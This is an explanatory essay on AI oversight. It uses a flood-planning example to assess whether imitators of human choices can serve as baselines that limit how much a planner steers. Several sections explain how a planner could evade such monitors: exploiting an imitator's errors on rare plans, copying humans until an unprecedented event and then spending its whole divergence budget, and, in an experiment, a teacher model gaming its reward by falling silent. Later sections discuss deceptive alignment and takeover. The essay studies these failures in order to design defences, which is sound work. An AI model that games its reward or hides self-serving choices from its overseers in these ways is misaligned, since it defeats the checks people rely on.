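Few people could judge a whole riverbed plan, but a chemist could check the reaction, an ecologist the effect on fish, and a lawyer the contract that keeps the planner involved. Christiano's work on approval-directed agents relied on a more ambitious version of this idea, in which a person works with many AI assistants and the system learns to reproduce what the team does. Byrnes has always doubted that those methods would work well, but he thinks approval-direction may still work without them.

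Even if specialists could judge every part, they might miss problems that arise between the parts. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents to follow the least helpful plans. In most of them, the steps were correct but the person or agent carried them out badly. One plan told people to use a single search to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. The instruction was sound, but the search tool led one participant to an irrelevant page. A rival plan that split the search in two worked every time. A specialist who checked the first plan step by step would probably have approved it.

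Involving people in each step also has mixed effects. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking travel and paying a credit card bill. Letting people edit the plan and supervise the steps helped them fix flawed plans and errors in execution. But it made the plans worse in some tasks, took a lot of mental effort, and left people no better at telling when to trust the outcome. The paper suggests that plausible-looking plans misled people.

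Splitting therefore works best as an addition to review, where one bad part is enough to reject a plan. To pick a plan, someone has to weigh the fish against the contract, and the specialists' separate verdicts don't do that. The city also has to decide who divides the plan, because a planner that did so could put plan R's monthly recalculation in a maintenance section that only the chemist reads.

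### Letting her decline to choose

The engineer could also say that she can't tell. This would stop the city from treating a guess as a judgement and show the auditor which picks have no informed human choice behind them. It works if she knows she is indifferent, but does little if a tidy description has persuaded her, because she then thinks she has a reason. Participants in Balepur and colleagues' experiment could declare a tie, yet everyone preferred the neat plan with the wrong answer.

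The city then needs a rule for what happens when she declines. Suppose careful engineers would decline to choose among the riverbed plans 70% of the time and pick R 1% of the time. If the planner chooses whenever they decline, it can carry out R 71% of the time without overriding a human choice. It would also have a reason to write plans that engineers can't understand.

Falling back on a familiar plan, such as higher river walls, removes that reason but gives up any benefit the new chemistry might have had. A public lottery keeps the new plans as options, as long as someone can recognise ten versions of R as one plan. The city could also postpone the choice and pay for trials, if there is time before the next flood.

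## How well can a machine predict what a person would choose?

The scores in the flood example depend on the auditor knowing how often careful people would pick each plan. In practice, she would usually have to estimate those rates with an imitator, and imitators make mistakes even when no planner is looking for mistakes to exploit.

### What a wrong probability does

Suppose the imitator gives plan H, the automatic gates and pumps, a 5% chance instead of the true 1%, and scales down the other plans' probabilities slightly to compensate. A planner that always picks H now scores 4.32 bits instead of 6.64, so the measured steering falls by about a third. A planner that picked H 4% of the time, four times as often as engineers do, could go undetected because it would seem to favour H less than people do.

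The opposite mistake, predicting too low a rate, leads to false accusations. Suppose engineers pick H 5% of the time but the imitator predicts 1%. A planner that copies the engineers exactly will then look tilted. An auditor testing for a 4% rate against the predicted 1% would need only about 115 picks, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 against it.

A quantilizer that uses the imitator's rates also inherits their errors. With q = 0.25 and H at the top of the planner's ranking, the mistaken 5% becomes a 20% chance of building H. The expected harm is then 200 units, instead of the 40 the designer thought was the limit.

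The usual tests of accuracy could easily miss such an error. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model, separates two of these tests. One measures how often the model's top prediction is right, and the other measures how much probability the model gives to the choice the person made. In the flood example, the imitator still ranks plan A first, so its top prediction is right 30% of the time with or without the mistake. On the second test, the mistake would raise the average score for the engineers' own picks only slightly, from 2.64 bits to 2.67. A wrong probability for a rare plan has little effect on an imitator's score because people seldom pick that plan, but a planner's steering is most likely to show up in such plans.

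### Chess moves

Chess offers some of the most precise measurements, because players have left millions of recorded games. The Maia models, which date back to 2020, predict the move that a person of a given strength will play, mistakes included, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. It predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, got 53.7%.

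An accuracy of 57% may be closer to the highest possible than it sounds, since equally strong players often choose different moves in the same position. Even an imitator that had the exact rates at which the engineers chose each flood plan would correctly predict an engineer's choice only 30% of the time.

The current position leaves out much of what determines a move. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it also received the seven previous positions. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses both the history of the game and the players' clocks. It matched 55.23% of human moves, while a version that received only the current position matched 47.61%. These figures come from a different set of games, so they don't show that Otter is worse than Maia-3. A model imitating the engineer would probably also need information about what she had read and how long she had to decide.

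### Centaur and its critics

The best-known attempt to predict choices across many kinds of task is Centaur, a model from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In some experiments people had to learn which of several slot machines paid best, and in others they chose between two products using expert ratings.

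Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from training and measured the probability Centaur assigned to each of their choices, given the instructions and everything the person had done before it. The typical probability was about 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and about 56% for Llama without the extra training.

Centaur improved on the psychologists' models by about 0.19 bits per choice, measured as in the flood example. That is a real advance, but overstating plan H fivefold in that example changed the average by less than 0.04 bits. An imitator could therefore match Centaur's whole improvement and still make that mistake.

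Several critics have questioned what Centaur learned. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four of the experiments with the instructions deleted or replaced by an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, it still did better than those models on two. Centaur did best with the full text, so it was using some of the text that had been removed, but they suspect that it relies heavily on patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to alternate.

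A later study partly answers this criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left their choices in place. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so past choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy.

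The same study gives a city more reason to doubt predictions about unfamiliar tasks. The eight most comparable models did almost equally well at predicting new people in familiar experiments. On eighteen new experiments their performance varied widely, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that wasn't trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models give a trustworthy estimate of how predictable people are in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, but that their estimates for other kinds haven't been validated.

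Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur continue from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one game, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through, and in some runs Centaur never switched. In another game, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. A single pick from an approved set doesn't depend on such a series. The weakness would matter more if the imitator had to make many linked decisions in a human's place, such as those of three towns on one river.

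Other critics object that Centaur doesn't work the way a mind does. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. An auditor needs only the right probabilities, but an imitator that arrives at them differently from people may not keep agreeing with people on a new kind of choice. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) defends Centaur's simulations, but its defence applies to a task close to the training data, and it treats distance from that data as a reason to use human participants.

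### Assistants and shoppers

A city that wants to predict what a careful engineer would pick has a reason to use a specially trained model rather than an ordinary AI assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistants were almost always worse at predicting people. The differences were small, but they grew with newer generations of the Qwen models, even as the versions without assistant training improved. Centaur, which was given extra training on human choices, did better than its starting model on experiments it had never encountered.

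Shopping is closer to picking a plan, because the shopper chooses one item from a list. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people using a shopping assistant with AI agents that simulated those same people. The agents completed the tasks and took about as many turns of conversation as the people did, but they chose different products. Duplicates made up 45% of the agents' selections and 23% of the people's.

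If an imitator of flood engineers bunched its picks in the same way, it would give too little probability to the plans that a minority of engineers prefer. An unsteered planner that sometimes picked those plans would then score too high. The result may also depend on which company's model the city uses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that products in the same assortment would get very different market shares depending on which AI model did the shopping.

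### Predicting one named person

If the city names its chief engineer as the careful human, a good estimate of what engineers in general would do may not be enough. Researchers have tried to predict individuals with "digital twins", language models that are given detailed information about one person and are meant to answer questions as that person would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many gave answers close to those of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only to a limited extent. A model could therefore achieve a low average error by giving typical answers, without using any information about the individual.

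Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show how this happens. They built digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They compared the people's answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

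| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins barely more accurate than demographic facts such as age, income and party did. They raised the correlation more, which measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

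Twins did somewhat better on group averages. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from a sample of ten people, which a city could fairly easily collect.

Some of the errors lean the same way, which is worse for a baseline than random noise. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they copied, and tended to treat technology as safe and under human control. Twins of the city's engineers might therefore overrate plan H, which puts software in control of the floodgates.

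Peng and colleagues summarise earlier studies that reported better results. Twins based on two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers on a second occasion, and twins based on the 500 questions reached 88%. But the data from the interview study are not public, and the 500-question study did not compare its twins with simpler alternatives, such as models given only a person's demographic facts. Both studies also used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the language models' training data.

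A twin can also leave questions to the person when its confidence is low. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins answered survey questions only when the model gave its answer more than 75% probability, and left the rest to the person. They answered about half the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a 7-point scale. An imitator that worked this way could send doubtful picks to the engineer, but the error on the confident answers suggests that it would fail to send some wrong ones.

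Chess shows how much data it can take to learn one person's habits. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier work improved predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points by further training the chess model Maia on a single player's games, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general version of Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. The gains can still be small. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), training Maia-2 on individual players improved average accuracy by only 0.5%. There would be less data for predicting which flood plan an engineer would choose, since no engineer has picked 5,000 flood plans and few have picked 20.

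Personal details cannot replace such records. In Psych-201, giving a model a participant's age, education, nationality or clinical diagnosis made almost no difference to its predictions of what that participant did.

### How well relatives do

People also find it hard to predict what someone else would choose. When a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of how accurate these surrogates are. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according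 to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

In that review, surrogates who had discussed the matter with the patient beforehand were not significantly more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which lists studies with a median accuracy of 71%, includes one in which surrogates who had talked about treatment with the patient did considerably better. Surrogates err partly because they cannot entirely put their own wishes aside, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found, and partly because they may differ from the patient in their attitude to risk.

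A high rate of correct predictions can be misleading when most people want the same thing. In a hypothetical stroke scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 cases. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. An imitator could likewise be right about most engineers but miss the few who would pick plan H.

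Some researchers have proposed algorithms that would predict the patient's choice instead. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea. They still wanted to make the decision themselves, and worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care. A language model could make such predictions if it had enough of the patient's writing or earlier answers. Given Peng and colleagues' results, one would have to check that it was predicting the patient's choice and not just the typical choice of someone of the same age and background.

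### Careful judgements

Most of these tests used choices people made quickly, but the baseline needs the choice a person would make after careful thought. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict careful judgements directly in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements. Some required a rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true, and people could search the web when making these.

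Each person gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and then had two chances to revise it, within about four minutes for the calculations and eight for the political statements. The aim was to predict the slow answers by learning mostly from the quick ones, which are easier to collect.

| Way of predicting the slow answer | Error, calculations | Error, political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
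| Best method tested | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Assume that people give the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The best method did much better than always guessing 50% on the calculations, but only slightly better on the political statements. It used only other people's answers to the same question, not the question's wording or the person's identity, so it would have no data to work from if nobody had yet judged the plans.

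The last row shows the risk of using a very capable model's own best answer to predict a careful human's. A predictor that knew every correct answer did much worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people remained unsure or were wrong even after several minutes. A careful engineer might well come closer to the truth than these volunteers did, but a model imitating her would still have to predict her remaining doubts and mistakes.

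Evans and colleagues reported serious limitations in their data. The slow answers differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped, and they found it hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, and much more data from each person. The research organisation Ought described the project in *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a step towards training fast systems to reproduce human judgements that took far longer to make. Ought has since discontinued the web app that collected the data.

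Binz and colleagues tested a later model, Centaur, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, and kept problems of that kind out of its training. Centaur typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. The extra training helped, but the predictions left far more uncertainty than in most of Centaur's other tests, and the problems were still short.

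### From short tasks to long plans

The engineer in the flood example has six hours to choose among eight plans. But the people modelled by Peng and colleagues' twins answered their 500 questions in an average of 145 minutes, about 17 seconds each. Players of fast chess have minutes for a whole game, and even the slow judgements in Evans and colleagues' study took less than ten minutes.

Longer deliberation could make a person easier or harder to predict. Careful engineers might all reach the same conclusion after six hours of reading, and an imitator with enough understanding could foresee it. But one of them might change her mind because of a figure on page 90, and the imitator would have to recognise that this figure mattered to her. A short summary of each plan, or a record of her earlier choices, might give no hint of that.

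Flood plans also differ from one another in more ways than products or chess moves do, and a capable planner will produce kinds of plan that no engineer has chosen between before. Choosing between them is an unfamiliar task, like those on which Oh and Gobet's models diverged.

The city could check the imitator by asking real people, but this takes a lot of work when the plans in question are rarely picked. The city would need about 190 picks from careful engineers, on average, to establish at odds of 100 to 1 that they pick plans like H 1% of the time rather than 5%. At six hours each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, and the result would hold only for plans similar to the ones the engineers had judged.

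## What happens when a planner can exploit errors in the imitation?

An imitator's mistakes do more damage when a planner can search through many plans. Suppose the imitator's probability for each plan is off by a random factor, which is less than two in about two-thirds of cases. Among eight plans, the most overrated one will typically have between two and three times its true human probability, and among a thousand, about nine times. The imitator is equally accurate in both cases, but the planner has more mistakes to choose from. Even if the planner isn't looking for mistakes and just selects the highest-scoring plan that a human might plausibly pick, it will tend to land on plans that the imitator wrongly rates as plausible.

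The usual way of training imitators leaves plenty of such mistakes, because overrating a plan that people rarely pick hardly changes an imitator's accuracy score. Suppose an imitator splits 1% of its probability evenly among a thousand plans that no engineer would ever pick. Its average score on real picks gets worse by only about 0.015 bits, but each of those plans now has a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of zero. A planner that always picks one of them scores 16.6 bits against the imitator, when its score against real engineers would be infinite.

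### Close to the imitator but far from the human

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse a machine that earns as much reward as it can while a KL limit keeps it near an imitator. They note that the developers of all the leading language models used a version of this arrangement at the time, with a model trained to predict text as the imitator.

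Under KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, the planner can be close to the imitator and the imitator close to the human while the planner is far from the human. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the human's coin never lands heads, and the imitator's lands heads 1% of the time. With the human first in the formula, the divergence between them is 0.015 bits. The planner copies the imitator exactly, so the divergence between those two is zero. But with the planner first, the divergence between planner and human is infinite, because the planner's coin sometimes lands heads and the human's never does.

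The order of the divergence matters here, as it did for the flood plans. Training reduces the human-first divergence, which the imitator's 1% hardly affects, but a limit on steering has to use the planner-first divergence, which depends heavily on that 1%.

### A switch that past picks can't rule out

The planner in the coin example only copies, but Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about a planner that pursues its own goal. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could predict the human's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

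The theorem applies to any goal and any kind of event that has never happened before. Once the event happens, there is a policy that does almost as well as possible at the goal, according to the idealised learner's predictions, and still has a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the goal, the event and one additional quantity, plus a constant. That quantity combines the target score with the probability of everything that has happened so far, and Cohen and colleagues admit that it is harder to interpret. The limit covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, however long that is, and does not depend on how safe the humans were.

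The proof works by giving every program a twin. In the flood example, it would go as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the engineers' picks.
2. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until the first request from a coastal city, and from then on predicts whichever pick best serves the planner's goal. Suppose this takes 20 extra bits.
3. The twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, because 2²⁰ is about a million.
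4. Until a coastal city asks, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so no record of past picks can change that ratio.
5. Every program has a twin like this, so when the coastal city does ask, at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight is on "now serve the planner's goal".

This switch therefore adds at most about 20 bits to the planner's measured steering, and only once. The imitator treats the planner's earlier actions as the human's, so after a few self-serving picks, the twins have predicted better than the originals and the imitator assigns a high probability to more such picks. A city that uses the imitator to measure steering could partly defend against this by giving the imitator only picks that real engineers made. Each self-serving pick could then add up to 20 bits. But the imitator would also lack information about what had already been built, which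 a careful engineer would want to know before her next pick.

More training data helps very little. It can rule out twins that should already have switched, but there are always events that haven't happened yet, and some are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data. A planner could copy the engineers until a simple unprecedented event occurs, using none of its KL limit, and then use the whole limit at once.

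The 20-bit figure is only an illustration, and a real program that searches for good plans would probably take hundreds of bits or more. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a limit of 20 bits over a planner's lifetime is unsafe. But a limit of a tenth of a bit per pick adds up to 1,000 bits over 10,000 picks, and a planner could save them all for one occasion.

The theorem also doesn't show whether doing almost as well as possible at the goal is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, because designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and because a capable machine might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about real systems as they approach that ideal.

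### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an openly available model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

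The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each token. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty, the teacher learned nothing. They then gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5 every time. The teacher used most of the nats in the first few turns, because once the transcript showed a silent teacher, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. It also used some to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but the teacher used almost all of them trying to stay silent.

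A planner that always produces a behaviour the imitator would produce in one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations is 10 nats from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while moving further than that from the people the imitator had learned from. They didn't count such conversations, though, and silent teachers may be more common in internet transcripts than in life, because transcripts can have missing lines.

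GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with less freedom to depart from the imitator. The margins of error are up to about five points.

| Comparison | Less free teacher judged better | Less free teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
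| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the budgets the same, the average divergence per token halved, but empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A low average per token can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

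The experiment shows that training can steer an imitator towards a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever choose, with only a small KL divergence. Here the behaviour was a teacher's silence, which is rude but not disastrous. The experiment does not confirm the theorem, as the paper acknowledges, because both the imitator and the training method were too weak. Silence is also simple for a different reason than the bad behaviour in the theory, which is simple because "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction.

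A planner that picks from an approved set can't fall silent, because no panel would approve an empty plan. But it could adopt an equally simple rule, such as always picking the plan that gives its own software the most to do. One reader of the paper suggested also checking whether the planner's behaviour looks normal in summary. Each of its picks over a year might look ordinary, while a one-line summary of them all would describe something no engineer would do. Nobody appears to have tested whether this check would catch the silent teacher.

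### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Instead of a weighted average of many models, it would use the lowest probability that any plausible model gives, a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

1. The imitator keeps many models of the human and weights them by how well they have predicted her.
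2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. It gives each option the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%. The imitator uses what is left over to ask the human.

Suppose only plans A, B and H have passed review, and three equally weighted models of the engineer remain.

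| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, river walls | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| B, movable barrier | 39% | 45% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| H, automatic gates and pumps | 1% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary imitator would use the average, and a planner that always picked H would score 5.64 bits against it. The same planner's score against the pessimistic imitator is infinite, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the engineer picking H. H can still be chosen if the imitator asks the engineer and she picks it.

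If one of the models the imitator keeps is an accurate model of the engineer, the lowest probability that any of them gives a plan can't be higher than her true probability of picking it. A planner therefore diverges from the pessimistic imitator at least as much as it diverges from the engineer, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. If the engineer would never pick a plan, no planner within the limit can pick it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

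The accurate model stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million means the guarantee holds with at least 99% probability. But the designer has to guess w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general advice on how to do so.

### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer. The cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over an unlimited future, so the imitator can't go on asking 1% of the time forever. It may still ask forever at a falling rate. For example, if its chance of asking on the nth pick were 1/√n, it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million picks and 20,000 times in the first 100 million.

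The proven limit on that total is far too large to be useful in practice. With eight plans and the values of α and w above, it is about 2 × 10³², so the imitator could ask about every pick for as long as any city lasts without reaching it. The limit is a worst case, and the researchers who proved it think that training on a batch of human choices beforehand would usually lower it a lot.

Their simulated example is more encouraging. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of how the employee decides. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The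 true model was always among the half million, which made the task much easier than imitating a flood engineer.

Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would have been extremely unlikely with the human in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. However, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the human. The theorem also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. This condition would fail if, for example, residents would accept a plan from their own engineer but protest against the same plan from a machine.

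All of these results also require the imitator's set of candidate models to include an accurate model of the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic. No existing computer can run the full method, and nobody has found a good approximation. One could train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the imitators might fail to account for the same possibility.

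The method also makes the planner less capable, because it may do only what a human might do and so will miss some of the best plans. Cohen and colleagues claim only "decently-superhuman performance" for it. When the models' predictions differ too much, the planner has to stop and leave the choice to the engineer. This will happen most often with unfamiliar kinds of plan, such as the riverbed chemistry, which she is least able to judge. She would still be making the choice, but it might be close to a guess.

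*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to the planner instead of the imitator. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the planner considers it possible that an action could bring a huge loss. After a long run of good results, it avoids untested schemes because it has a lot to lose. When it expects to do badly, it hands control to a trusted human or other mentor. The paper includes a proof that the planner never brings about an event with a simple enough description unless a mentor has brought it about before. This addresses the kind of unprecedented event that the twins in the earlier proof wait for.

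### Which distance to penalise

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would work worse here. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of plans. With a limit of 0.1, a planner could raise H from 1% to 11% by taking ten percentage points from plans that serve its goal less well, and it could likewise add ten points to a plan that engineers would never pick. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the planner's goal. This holds even if the designer compares the planner with the actual human instead of an imitation.

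Chi-squared divergence looks more promising because it is more sensitive to rare options. If a planner always chose an option that the imitator would choose 1 time in 22,000, its KL divergence from the imitator would be 14.4 bits, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 22,000. Under a chi-squared limit, the silent teacher's silence would have counted far more against the limit than ordinary changes of style.

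Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model. A small model supplied the reward for its answers, and a larger, more reliable model supplied the true score, which stood in for what people wanted. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two is small, but the chi-squared results varied less from run to run.

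Their theorem gives a minimum for the true result. It depends on r, the correlation between the planner's score and the true value of its actions when the base policy is in charge. If one measures gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, a planner that raises its score by one standard deviation must improve the true result by at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the planner raises its score by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

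Neither the penalty nor the theorem corrects a faulty imitator. In the coin example, the chi-squared divergence is also tiny between human and imitator, zero between planner and imitator, and infinite between planner and human. If the base policy is an imitator, the theorem compares the planner's results with the imitator's, not the engineer's. r then has to hold for the choices the imitator would make, including ones the engineer never would. A stricter penalty discourages the planner more strongly from exploiting the imitator's mistakes, whereas the pessimistic imitator is designed to remove them.

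### Could the imitator have aims of its own?

The discussion so far has assumed that the imitator's errors are accidental. If the imitator had aims of its own, its errors might serve them, and the baseline would no longer be independent of machine aims. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider an extreme version of this worry, that an advanced imitator of humans might take control of the world and cause or allow human extinction. They think this is very unlikely because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

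Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, three of which matter for picking plans. One, taken from David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might mistake the engineers' picks for a perfect optimiser's and start to pick like one. They reply that a model has to explain all the data. They argue that a model that predicts human picks in most situations and perfect picks in a few special ones is needlessly complicated, and that people's best efforts are easy to tell apart from perfect ones.

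This is compatible with the theorem about twins, which Hutter and Cohen also helped to prove. In that theorem, the imitator gives some weight to programs that start to optimise when something new happens. If such a twin has a weight of one in a million, an imitator acting alone would follow it about once in a million times, but a planner whose goal favours what the twin predicts can follow it every time. An imitator can therefore be fairly safe by itself and still be an unsafe baseline for a planner to stay close to. Cohen and Hutter think the danger of extinction from planners trained for long-term success is much greater.

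Another argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator able to predict human planning must contain something that can plan, which might then plan for itself. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal and a list of available actions. The imitator would predict the engineer's pick by running the routine with her goals and options. The argument doesn't explain why the routine would start planning for other goals or acting on the results.

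The third argument adapts the idea of deceptive alignment from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce an imitator that contains an agent with its own goals. The agent would predict people accurately during training so that training would not change it, then pursue its goals later. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would believe that it was running on a computer on Earth and would still exist after the current prediction, since it would need neither belief to predict people. They also argue that during training its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the predicting. A constant "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not decisive and depends on how developers build the network. They also note that the original paper's examples concern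 reinforcement learning, though Hubinger thinks its conclusions apply more widely.

Christiano's random checks would catch an imitator of this kind if it often made self-serving errors, but they would almost certainly miss a single false prediction about an important choice.

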